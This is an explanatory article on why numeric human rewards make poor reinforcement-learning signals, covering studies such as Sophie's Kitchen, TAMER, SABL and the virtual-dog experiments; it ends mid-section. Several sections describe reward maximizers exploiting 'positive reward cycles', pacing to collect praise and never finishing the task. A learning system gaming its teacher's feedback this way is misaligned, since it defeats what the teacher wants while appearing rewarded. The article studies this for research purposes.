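# Why people find numeric reward hard to give as teaching feedback, and what that implies for learning from human feedback

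## Rewards, ratings, approval and comparisons: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error, using numbers that measure how well it is doing. In most applications a programmer writes a rule that computes those numbers, for instance from the score of a video game. For many tasks, such as tidying a kitchen or giving a helpful answer, nobody knows how to write such a rule, but most people can recognise a good result. A human teacher can then replace the rule by watching the learner and rating its behaviour with a number, calling it "good" or "bad", or picking the better of two attempts. Researchers have tried all three methods since the mid-2000s, and many have come to see numeric ratings as the problematic one.

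### Reward, value and advantage

Sutton and Barto give the standard account in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, the learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a reward, which is a single number R. In one of the chapter's examples, golf, the state is where the ball lies, the action is the choice of club, and every stroke brings a reward of −1 until the ball is in the hole.

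A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. Formally, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy doesn't have to be good. For example, a golfer who uses a putter for every shot, including the tee shot, is following a policy.

What the learner tries to make large is the return, the sum of all future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

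The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. On the chapter's imaginary hole, the putter-only golfer needs six strokes from the tee. With γ at 1, the return is −6. With γ at 0.9, it is about −4.7, because later strokes count for less. With γ at 0, only the next stroke counts and every club earns the same reward of −1, so the golfer has no reason to switch from the putter. Researchers call a learner with γ at 0 myopic.

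The action value Q is the return the learner can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[G | state s, action a, then policy π]

Suppose one good drive from the tee would leave the ball three putts from the hole. For the putter-only golfer, the action value at the tee is then −4 for the driver and −6 for the putter. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of the action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action. This golfer always putts, so V(s) is also −6.

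Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes advantage as roughly how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current way of behaving. The driver's advantage at the tee is +2. Once the golfer routinely drives from the tee, V rises to −4 and the driver's advantage drops to zero, even though the shot is just as good as before. A reward, unlike an advantage, doesn't change as the learner improves, so the reward for the stroke is −1 throughout.

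Sutton and Barto add that a reward should express what the designer wants done, not how to do it. A chess program should earn reward for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it may find ways to capture pieces while losing the game.

### Formats of feedback, and two ways to use it

Human judgments come in three main formats. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a rating as a function that assigns a stretch of behaviour one value from a fixed set. Ratings from 1 to 10 are numeric feedback, which much of the literature calls scalar feedback, while ratings limited to −1 and 1 are binary feedback. A comparison takes two stretches of behaviour and returns "better", "worse" or "equal".

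These types of feedback overlap in practice. In the experiments that Knox and Stone (2014) report in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, teachers had only two keys, worth +1 and −1. They were told that pressing faster meant stronger feedback, so the two keys produced graded numbers. Comparisons can also be graded. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), teachers used a slider to compare two robot trajectories, which let them give a more nuanced answer than simply choosing one.

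Whatever the format, a designer can feed the judgments straight to the learner as it acts. A very bare version appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019). The teacher's judgment f is −1, 0 or 1, and the program updates the policy in the direction

f × ∇ log π(a|s)

The gradient term is the adjustment that would make the action just taken more likely. An f of 1 applies the adjustment, −1 reverses it, and 0 changes nothing. Because people take time to react, the program matches each judgment to what the learner was doing about a second earlier.

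The alternative is to fit a reward model first. Teachers judge samples of behaviour, this model learns to predict their judgments as rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains the learner on the predictions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The paper also gives a practical reason for using a reward model. A learner may need weeks of play to master an Atari game, and no teacher can judge every move.

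How the fitting works depends on the format. With ratings, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues adjust the model until its predicted rewards, summed over a stretch of behaviour, come as close as possible to the teacher's score. With comparisons, the usual recipe, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, turns a difference in predicted reward into a probability:

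P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model. Most people now use "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, to mean fitting a reward model to comparisons and then using it to train a learner. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many people use the term as though "feedback" meant "preferences".

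TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, fits a model of the teacher's signal but does not add up the predictions over time. The learner takes the action with the highest predicted signal. So the number a teacher types has no fixed meaning until a designer picks one. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows this mathematically by analysing one algorithm, assuming in turn that the feedback is a reward, that it describes a policy, and that it is an advantage.

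### What a number must do to serve as a reward

Treating the teacher's number as a reward is the most demanding of these readings, because a reward maximizer does arithmetic on that number. A teacher might, for example, score each action from 0 to 10, as people score films.

**In a task that ends, the zero has to separate good from bad.** If a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the task ends, adding a constant can change which policy is best. Sutton and Barto's maze robot receives −1 for each step before it escapes, so its best policy is to escape as quickly as possible. If 2 were added to every reward, each step inside the maze would give +1, and the best policy would be to never leave.

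A 0 to 10 scale has no negative numbers, so every score above zero adds to a learner's total reward. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to rate a robot from 1 to 10 as it played a card game, trying repeatedly until it found three matching cards. Correct selections averaged 9.87 and wrong ones 4.20. These scores clearly separate success from failure, but a failure followed by a success totals 14.07, against 9.87 for finding the cards at once. Discounting later rewards helps only if it is steep. With a discount factor γ above about 0.57, a learner that maximized these average scores would do best to keep failing. Georgiou and colleagues did not add the scores up; they trained models to predict them. In Knox and Stone's 2014 experiments, live teachers gave mostly positive feedback, which also gave far-sighted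 learners a reason to avoid the goal.

**Equal differences in score have to mean equal differences in value.** A reward maximizer compares averages, so it treats a sure 5 and a coin toss between 3 and 7 as equally good. That is right only if the teacher thinks 7 is better than 5 by as much as 5 is better than 3. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) uses these numbers to argue that people are unlikely to scale their feedback this way. If the teacher considers 3 and 5 both bad and 7 good, the coin toss is the better choice, but the learner can't tell that from the scores.

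**Rewards have to make sense when added up over time.** A teacher who can see where an action leads will often score it on that basis. For example, a robot carrying a cup to a table might reach a fork. The direct route would finish the job and earns a 6. The detour earns a 4, since the teacher can see that it also reaches the table, and its last leg then earns a 5. The teacher prefers the direct route, 6 to 4, but the undiscounted sum favours the detour, 9 to 6, because it counts the arrival twice, once when the teacher foresaw it and again when it happened. Knox and Stone built TAMER in 2009 around this observation. They argued that an attentive teacher has already weighed the long-term effects, so the signal is a label on recent behaviour and "not an exact replacement" for a reward function.

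Changing the feedback format solves only part of this problem. A press of "good" or "bad" has an obvious sign, but a program can still add the presses up, and the keys in Knox and Stone's 2014 experiments were worth +1 and −1. With a comparison, the teacher doesn't have to choose a zero point or a step size. But the reward model still has to produce numbers, and the formula above fixes only the differences between them, because adding the same constant to r₁ and r₂ doesn't change the predicted probability. This is harmless if every piece of behaviour is a single answer, but the maze problem can come back if the learner can choose how long to keep going.

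### The claim, and two others that travel with it

Leike and colleagues write that people "generally do poorly" at training reinforcement learners by giving scalar rewards directly, and they offer two reasons. Teachers often shape the reward, meaning they reward steps toward the goal as well as the goal itself, which goes against Sutton and Barto's rule. Their rewards also depend on the learner's policy, so the same action can earn praise early in training and a scolding later.

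The sentence is based on earlier work, which it cites, rather than a new experiment. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had already tested the underlying assumption by having untrained people teach a simulated robot and checking whether their rewards were compatible with the assumptions of reinforcement learning. The 2018 paper also qualifies its verdict. It says that a teacher's hints can be useful when a reward model incorporates them, and that which feedback format to use in each domain is still an open question.

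Both reasons in Leike and colleagues' paper concern what the numbers mean. A teacher could shape the reward, and shift it with the learner's progress, while being completely consistent and finding the job easy. Later summaries tend to obscure this distinction. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, write that studies have shown people's numeric rewards to be "nonoptimal", citing one paper, apparently Leike and colleagues'. The survey also calls binary feedback unpredictable. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes human ratings as "costly, slow, and inconsistent" and presents pairwise comparison as the solution to the inconsistency. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) prefers binary feedback because it should burden teachers less and because noise in it is easier to correct.

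The idea that numeric reward is hard to give combines three separate claims, and each would call for a different fix. If teachers are inconsistent, scoring the same behaviour 6 today and 8 tomorrow, then averaging the scores or using a coarser scale may be enough. If teachers use the numbers to express something other than reward, averaging won't help, because a thousand careful scores of 4.20 for failure still give the learner a positive reward for failing. The designer has to interpret the numbers differently. If numbers simply take more effort to give, a better interface or fewer requests for scores may help.

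The claim about meaning has the most direct support from later experiments, including a test by MacGlashan and colleagues where people's feedback was positive or negative depending on the learner's past behaviour. The case that people score inconsistently depends a good deal on how close two scores must be to count as the same.

Researchers have most often taken for granted the claim that some kinds of feedback take less effort to give than others. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues say that comparisons are popular because relative judgments are assumed to be easier than absolute ones. The evidence is limited and suggests that the differences are small. Yu and colleagues had 45 crowdworkers label 200 short robot clips as good or bad and another 45 score the same clips from 0 to 10. The average session took 29 minutes 22 seconds for the labels and 29 minutes 56 seconds for the scores. Time is only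 a rough measure of mental effort, though, and about ten minutes of each session went on watching the clips. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, teachers reported that plain choices were slightly easier than a slider, but the robot learned markedly better from the slider.

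## What people try to say through a reward signal

The first programs that learned from people's rewards treated them much like points in a video game. One of the earliest was Cobot, a chat program that joined LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, as a character. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe letting LambdaMOO's users train it from May to October 2000. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" counted for less. The program credited each signal to its latest action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones, as reinforcement learners do with any reward.

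This worked for the most dedicated teachers. One of them, User M, gave feedback on 594 actions and clearly liked roll calls. The policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time. Yet the average reward, which normally rises as a reinforcement learner improves, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues think that people got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users stopped sending feedback. User M sent less even as Cobot learned to do what M wanted. Of the 254 users who trained Cobot, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer.

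A video game, by contrast, keeps awarding points as long as someone plays. Isbell and colleagues recognized this difference, but their algorithm still treated every signal as a judgment of what Cobot had just done. Other early systems relied on the same assumption, and a few years later a group at MIT tested whether people use rewards that way.

### Sophie's Kitchen

For their study *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal built a game in which a simulated robot called Sophie has to bake a cake. Sophie must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Eighteen people played for as long as they thought necessary and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the baking Sophie could then do alone.

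Players taught Sophie, the robot, with the mouse. Dragging up made a bar greener, dragging down made it redder, and letting go sent Sophie a number between −1 and 1. Players could do this at any time, and Sophie kept moving while they did. If a player clicked on an object first, the game highlighted it and recorded the message as about that object, but the learning algorithm did not use this information. The instructions described the messages as feedback and said that players could not tell Sophie what to do.

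Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the action value Q for every action in every state. After each action, the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the action led to, and the maximum is the highest estimate among the actions available in s′. The 0.75 is the discount rate γ, and the 0.3 sets the size of each correction.

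Seventeen of the 18 players succeeded in teaching Sophie the task, but many of them used rewards to point at what the robot should do next, which the formula cannot represent. For eight players, fewer than half of the rewards they attached to objects concerned the object Sophie had last used. To find an unambiguous case, Thomaz and colleagues also looked at rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of the robot. Praising an empty bowl makes sense only as a suggestion to pick it up, because an empty bowl on a shelf is no progress toward a cake. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards.

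Q-learning wrongly credits such a hint to the action Sophie has just taken. Suppose all the estimates are zero and Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, which doesn't help. The player clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "take this next". The program adds 0.3 to the value of putting the spoon back and doesn't change the value of taking the bowl. Sophie is now more likely to put the spoon back again.

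The 15 out of 18 figure may overstate how often people would do this with a plain slider, because here they could point to objects by clicking on them. Some players also said they didn't understand what the object rewards meant to Sophie. Still, several said in interviews that they were trying to show Sophie which object to use, though the instructions hadn't encouraged this.

In response, the researchers gave players a separate way to offer hints. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance and found significant improvements on several measures of learning. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing their longer 2008 account, explains that guidance kept Sophie out of unhelpful states and let players see progress sooner. MacQuarrie also reports that Sophie needed 39% fewer actions with guidance, but that figure appears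 to come from sessions with a single expert, so it's a poor guide to how much ordinary players gained.

In another version, Sophie looked at objects before acting, and looked longer when it was less certain what to do. Players then gave more guidance when the robot was uncertain and less when it wasn't. So people gave hints when they could see that the learner needed them, rather than out of habit. This is sensible teaching, but it isn't how a fixed reward function works.

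### Why so much of the feedback is positive

On average, 69.8% of each player's rewards in the original study were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of their sessions, long before the robot, Sophie, behaved correctly, so they weren't only rewarding good performance.

Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations. Players may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child, and several said they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have stopped giving negative rewards because these seemed to have no effect. A Q-learner that receives −1 lowers an estimate and carries on, which can look as if it ignored the feedback.

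Later versions of the game gave some support to both. MacQuarrie reports that when players could aim a reward at the robot itself, the numbers of positive and negative rewards evened out, as expected if some of the praise had been encouragement. In another version, Sophie responded to negative feedback by undoing its last action where it could. Players felt less ignored, and the robot learned faster. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal conclude in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that negative feedback is partly about the past and partly about what the learner should do next. A player who scolds Sophie for picking up the wrong object usually also wants it to put the object down, but a reward of −1 conveys only that picking it up was wrong.

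Designers had been limiting the damage from surplus praise, perhaps without realizing it, by making their learners give less weight to future reward. Knox and Stone noticed in their 2014 article that every earlier system for learning from human reward had discounted the future more steeply than usual. The discount factor, γ, is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but it was 0.75 for Sophie, 0.7 for Cobot and 0 for TAMER. Steep discounting limits what a learner can gain by putting off the goal to collect more praise. A reward of +1 at every step forever is worth 100 when γ is 0.99, but only 4 when γ is 0.75.

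In the 2006 study, players also sent rewards more and more often over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected them to tire and send fewer. This contradicts what happened with Cobot. By the third quarter, many players were sending about one reward per action. In interviews, players said they had come to realize their feedback was working, even though Sophie never reacted to it immediately. Many also tried object rewards early on and abandoned them when they didn't work.

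The two studies may not conflict. Sophie's players were in a paid session with a definite goal, and could leave once they thought the robot had learned the task. Cobot's users had months to become satisfied or bored. In both cases, how much feedback people gave depended on what they thought it would achieve. This is a problem for a reinforcement learner, which benefits most from rewards early in training, when Sophie's players sent the fewest.

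The study had only 18 participants, and they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, higher than most people would. A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some of the analysis covers only the 13 people who finished the task. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The guidance result is more reliable, since it appeared in nearly everyone and the researchers used it to improve the robot's learning.

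### Which action a reward belongs to

Even a teacher who only wants to judge past actions needs time to react. When Knox and Stone built TAMER in 2009, they assumed that nobody can respond to an action in less than 0.2 seconds. This delay hardly mattered in Tetris, because the learner placed less than one piece per second. But they also tested TAMER on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb one. The car chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time a teacher had pressed a key, it had usually moved on to another action.

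TAMER handles this by dividing the credit for each key press among several recent actions. The designer first chooses a probability distribution f for the teacher's delay. An action that began t₂ seconds before the key press and ended t₁ seconds before it then receives the share

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

Each action's share of the credit is the probability that the teacher was responding to it, and the shares add up to 1. For the car, Knox and Stone made every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because no one could have reacted to it yet. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. TAMER then averages the descriptions of these actions, weighted by their shares, and adjusts its model so that the prediction for this average moves closer to the teacher's signal.

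On any one key press, most of the credit goes to actions the teacher didn't have in mind. Over many presses, these errors should largely average out, because the action the teacher dislikes will keep appearing among the credited actions while the others vary.

TAMER relies on people judging what they have just seen. Knox, Stone and Breazeal explicitly assume that feedback is late only by the time it takes to form a judgment and communicate it. That is reasonable for a judgment of a past action, but a hint about the next action comes before that action. TAMER assigns feedback only to past actions, so it would credit the hint to whatever the learner was doing up to 0.6 seconds earlier.

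### What silence means

Teachers don't respond to everything, so a designer has to decide how the program should treat silence. TAMER skips its update when no signal arrives, because the teacher may not be paying attention or may have finished. A program could instead count silence as a reward of zero. Its estimates would then drift back toward zero, so a teacher who stopped responding out of satisfaction would gradually erase what the program had learned.

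Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, argue that a teacher's silence is often feedback too. They grouped the teachers in their studies by when each one gave explicit feedback. In one group, 125 teachers usually rewarded correct actions and did not respond to incorrect ones, so their silence tended to mean "wrong". Another 93 usually responded to both correct and incorrect actions. Only six usually punished errors and stayed silent after correct actions, and three rarely responded to anything.

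Their method, SABL, doesn't add rewards up. It asks which policy the teacher is probably trying to teach, given everything the teacher has and hasn't said. The model has three parameters. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that looks correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that looks wrong with probability μ⁻. This gives

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

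P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A teacher who nearly always praises and seldom scolds might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. This teacher stays silent with probability 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after a wrong one. Silence is about four and a half times as likely after a wrong action, so it is good evidence of an error. If the two μ values are equal, silence is equally likely after either action and gives no evidence about which one occurred.

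A program seldom knows a new teacher's habits, so Loftin and colleagues also built I-SABL, which infers them. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in one situation, the program can review the teacher's responses there. If the teacher praised correct actions but didn't respond to wrong ones, the teacher probably doesn't scold, and silences in other situations become informative too. In practice, I-SABL does this for all situations together, weighting every combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ by how well it explains the record so far.

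The researchers tested both methods with an online game in which people taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Rats came from 12 positions, the dog could run in four directions, and teachers stopped when they felt that the dog had learned enough or would learn no more. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a TAMER-like learner that ignored silence and 19% for a Cobot-like learner that counted silence as zero. In a second study, with only dog trainers as teachers, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

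The second comparison is probably the better test of whether silence matters. In the accompanying simulations, SABL ran with both μ values fixed at 0.1, so it learned nothing from silence. If the researchers used the same setting with people, SABL's lead in the first study came from treating feedback as evidence about a policy instead of as a quantity, and I-SABL's further gain came from learning from silence. The size of that gain is uncertain, because SABL fell from 53% to 23% between the two studies and only 26 of the 43 people in the second finished training at least one dog.

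### Letting people choose how and when to respond

Sophie's players had to improvise their guidance, but Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, let people choose between judging and instructing. Thirty-two participants watched six 20-second videos of a robot arm making a salad, two successful and four with errors. For each video they could call the behaviour "good" or "bad" or pick a correction, such as "move to left" or "close gripper". They also marked the part of the video their feedback was about.

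People tended to evaluate successes and correct errors. They marked shorter stretches of video for errors than for successes, and the worse they considered an error, the shorter the stretch. A designer who applies every signal to the same fixed window is therefore likely to spread criticism over too much behavior and praise over too little.

This pattern was weaker when the robot tipped dishwasher pods into the salad, which participants rated the worst mistake. More of them used "bad" for this error than for the others. One explained that the trouble was "not about movements", since the robot didn't seem to know that the pods were inedible, and no series of arm movements would teach it that. So people seem to give corrections when the available ones fit the mistake. But the robot in these videos never learned, and teachers who could watch it improve might choose differently. The prompt asked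 people to help the robot perform better, which may also have nudged them toward instructing.

Designers also usually decide when the teacher gives feedback. A program can avoid ambiguous silence by asking for a judgment, and Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how asking affects the answers. Their 44 participants sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a robot fetched and carried around them. A pop-up asked whether the robot had kept enough distance from others, and people answered with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group saw the question after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt, while the other opened it whenever they liked.

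Asking people for judgments produced more of them, 9.2 per person compared with 5.2 when people chose their own moments, with no clear increase in mental effort. But 93% of the requested judgments were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. The volunteered judgments also matched much more closely how safe people said they had felt. There was weaker evidence that the volunteered judgments tracked how near the robot had come to hitting the person.

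The design probably exaggerates the difference. The prompt arrived just as the robot completed a delivery, when people were likely to be pleased with it. The robots also stopped automatically before any collision, so the distance was always literally "sufficient". The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback, although Loftin and colleagues' results suggest that some of those silences may have meant something. Even so, a program that asks for feedback at fixed intervals can easily miss the moment when a person is alarmed.

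### Replacing the slider with two buttons

With two buttons, the teacher doesn't have to decide whether an action deserves 0.4 or 0.7. People can still show strength by pressing repeatedly, and Cobot added up repeated rewards for the same action. SABL ignores repeated presses and counts only the last one before the next action. Delay and silence are just as much of a problem when teachers don't choose a number. TAMER's teachers used two keys, as did those of many later systems, and Loftin and colleagues studied only rewards and punishments of fixed size.

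People can also give more praise than criticism when a robot isn't learning. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) had 14 people watch recordings of a robot moving a soft toy and press "p" for positive or "n" for negative as often as they liked. Half of the recordings showed clear failures, but participants still gave 1.7 times as much positive as negative feedback on average. The ratio was 2.7 when the robot's screen displayed a cuter face, though with so few people this effect could be chance. Some of the praise may have been deserved, since a failed attempt can include some good moves. But because the robot wasn't learning, the extra praise can't have been a response to its progress. Several participants talked about the robot as though it needed encouragement, including one who said it was "trying his best".

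Eggers and colleagues tried to correct for this with a version of TAMER that randomly turns some positive feedback into negative when a teacher seems too generous. It did better than ordinary TAMER in a small grid game where two-thirds of the feedback was positive. But the program decides who is too generous by comparing the teacher's feedback with the game's own reward, and a teacher is much less necessary when a task already has a reliable reward.

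Guidance is the hardest of these problems to detect when people give feedback with buttons. Thomaz and colleagues could recognize it only because players had clicked on a bowl that Sophie hadn't touched. If players had only "good" and "bad" buttons, a player who wanted Sophie to take the bowl could still press "good" as the robot turned toward the shelf, but the press would be recorded only as approval of the turn.

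## Rewards given as messages rather than as a quantity to maximize

Even a teacher who only judges the action just taken can mislead a learner that adds up rewards. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give the example of a two-year-old whose parents give him candy when he uses the toilet for the first time. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that using the toilet must be correct, since his parents gave him candy for it.

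Ho and colleagues turn this into two hypotheses about teachers. If teachers use feedback as reinforcement, they give rewards and punishments as incentives and expect the learner to do whatever brings the most reward. If they use feedback as communication, they use it to signal whether an action was right or wrong and expect the learner to work out what behaviour they want.

### A learner for each hypothesis

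Ho and colleagues made the hypotheses precise by describing the learner that each kind of teaching would suit. Reinforcement would suit an ordinary reward maximizer, which uses the teacher's feedback f as the reward and takes the action with the highest action value Q.

For communication, it is a learner that treats feedback as evidence. Like Loftin and colleagues' SABL, it works out which policy π* the teacher probably has in mind, using Bayes' rule:

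P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

In each state, it then takes the action that is most likely to be the correct one. Unlike SABL, it also uses the strength of the feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1:

P(f | correct action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2f))

P(f | wrong action) = 1 / (1 + e^(2f))

Dividing the first line by the second gives e^(2f), the factor by which one piece of feedback multiplies the odds that the action was correct. Feedback of +1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, +0.5 by about 2.7, and 0 leaves them unchanged.

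In simple tasks, a learner that maximizes reward and one that reads reward as a message do the same thing. If a teacher rewards a rat for pressing a lever, the rat should press the lever whether it wants the reward or has understood the message. The two learners behave differently only when a task has several steps and the learner can go back.

### A loop that pays better than the goal

Suppose a learner starts on tile A and has to go to tile B and then to the goal, where the task ends. The teacher gives +1 for each step forward and 0 for a step back. With a discount of 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth

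1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Shuttling between A and B forever earns +1 on every other step, which is worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

A reward maximizer will therefore never go to the goal, even though the teacher has praised only correct moves. A loop like this, which brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward, is called a positive reward cycle. Ho and colleagues prove that if such a loop is worth more than the target behaviour, and the teacher's feedback stays the same, a reward maximizer can't end up with the target behaviour, because it settles on whatever has the highest value.

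A time limit doesn't solve the problem. With four steps available, the learner can go to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal, collecting three rewards instead of two.

Some other changes do make the loop worth less than the direct route. One is a discount below about 0.62, which shrinks the later rewards quickly enough. Another is a reward of −1 for each step back, which lowers the loop's value to about 0.53. The teacher could also reward only the final step, or make the final reward much larger than the others, though that final reward would have to be more than about 4.7 with a discount of 0.9, and nearly 50 with a discount of 0.99.

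The learner that treats feedback as evidence needs none of these changes. Each +1 increases its confidence that forward is the right direction, and it has no incentive to go back to collect another +1.

### Teaching a virtual dog

Ho and colleagues used a slightly larger version of this problem to find out what kind of learner people have in mind. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine tiles, and the house is in the top right corner. The dog should follow the path, up twice and then right twice, and stay out of the garden, which covers the four tiles in the bottom right. After each move, the teacher responds on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

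The researchers were especially interested in a six-step loop: up, up, right, down, down, left. The dog makes three correct moves, cuts back through the garden and returns to its starting tile. A teacher who rewards correct moves and punishes wrong ones would punish the dog for entering the garden and going further in, but reward it for the other four steps.

In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 moves, each made by a different dog. Thirty-six gave feedback with at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers established this by asking the teachers which combinations of treatment a dog would like, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that a scolding is worth exactly −0.5. For example, 35 of the 39 said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing.

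One possible explanation is that people saw "good dog" as a message and a biscuit as a payment, and the scale mixed the two. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 more people, half with a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and half with a purely verbal one. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

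The first group's feedback mostly followed one of two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the task. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same data, found only one person whose feedback looked suitable for a reward maximizer.

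A teacher might reward every small success at first and phase these rewards out later, which would remove the loops. To test this, the second set of experiments had 37 people each train one dog for eight "game days". The dog followed a script in which it improved steadily, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the six-step loop on day eight. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 teachers gave it a positive total.

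Another 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop. They gave the loop only +0.19 on average, which was not clearly different from zero. So people do phase rewards out, but slowly. They were still giving about +0.43 for each correct step, and this experiment didn't test for other loops, such as walking back and forth on the path.

### When the learner exploits the loop

In these experiments, the dogs either made single moves or followed a script, so nobody saw a learner exploit the rewards. In the third set, Ho and colleagues used real learning algorithms. They ran three experiments with 180 people each and randomly assigned every teacher one of six learners, four that maximized reward and two that treated feedback as evidence. One experiment used dogs that sometimes moved at random, another used dogs that never did, and the third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to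 reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

People taught every type of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to learners that treated feedback as evidence. The reward maximizers tended to walk around on the path collecting praise instead of finishing the task. Maximizers that planned ahead using a map of the grid did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding loops that kept earning praise.

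A teacher who sees a dog pacing up and down for praise could stop praising it. But people didn't cut their rewards for the intermediate steps any more with reward maximizers than with the other learners. In one experiment, they gave slightly more to the learners that planned ahead.

The task itself was not too hard for these learners. Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished the dog for entering the garden or walking backwards. With this feedback, all six learners mastered the task in the time available.

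The experiments are strong evidence that people don't naturally design rewards for a reward maximizer. They are weaker evidence about how often loops would cause trouble elsewhere, because the researchers chose a grid on which sensible right-or-wrong feedback produces a loop. The teachers also had only ten short game days to notice the problem, and nobody had told them how the learner used their feedback. Ho and colleagues add that a reward can be both a message and something to maximize. A treat probably works as a sign of approval partly because dogs like treats, and few people would use a shock to mean "correct".

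Learners also have a reason to treat feedback as information, whatever the teacher intends. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a student whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. After he graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but he keeps writing that way. A reward maximizer would eventually stop without the praise, but if the praise was information about good writing, it is still true after the mentor has gone. This is an argument about how people ought to learn from feedback, but it fits the Cobot study, where satisfied users stopped sending rewards.

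### Discounting and tasks that end

Positive reward cycles could explain why earlier systems for learning from people discounted the future so steeply. Knox and Stone, who call these cycles "positive circuits", tested this explanation in their 2014 article. They expected trouble whenever feedback is mostly positive, the learner gives weight to rewards far in the future, and the task ends at a goal, because reaching the goal ends the positive feedback.

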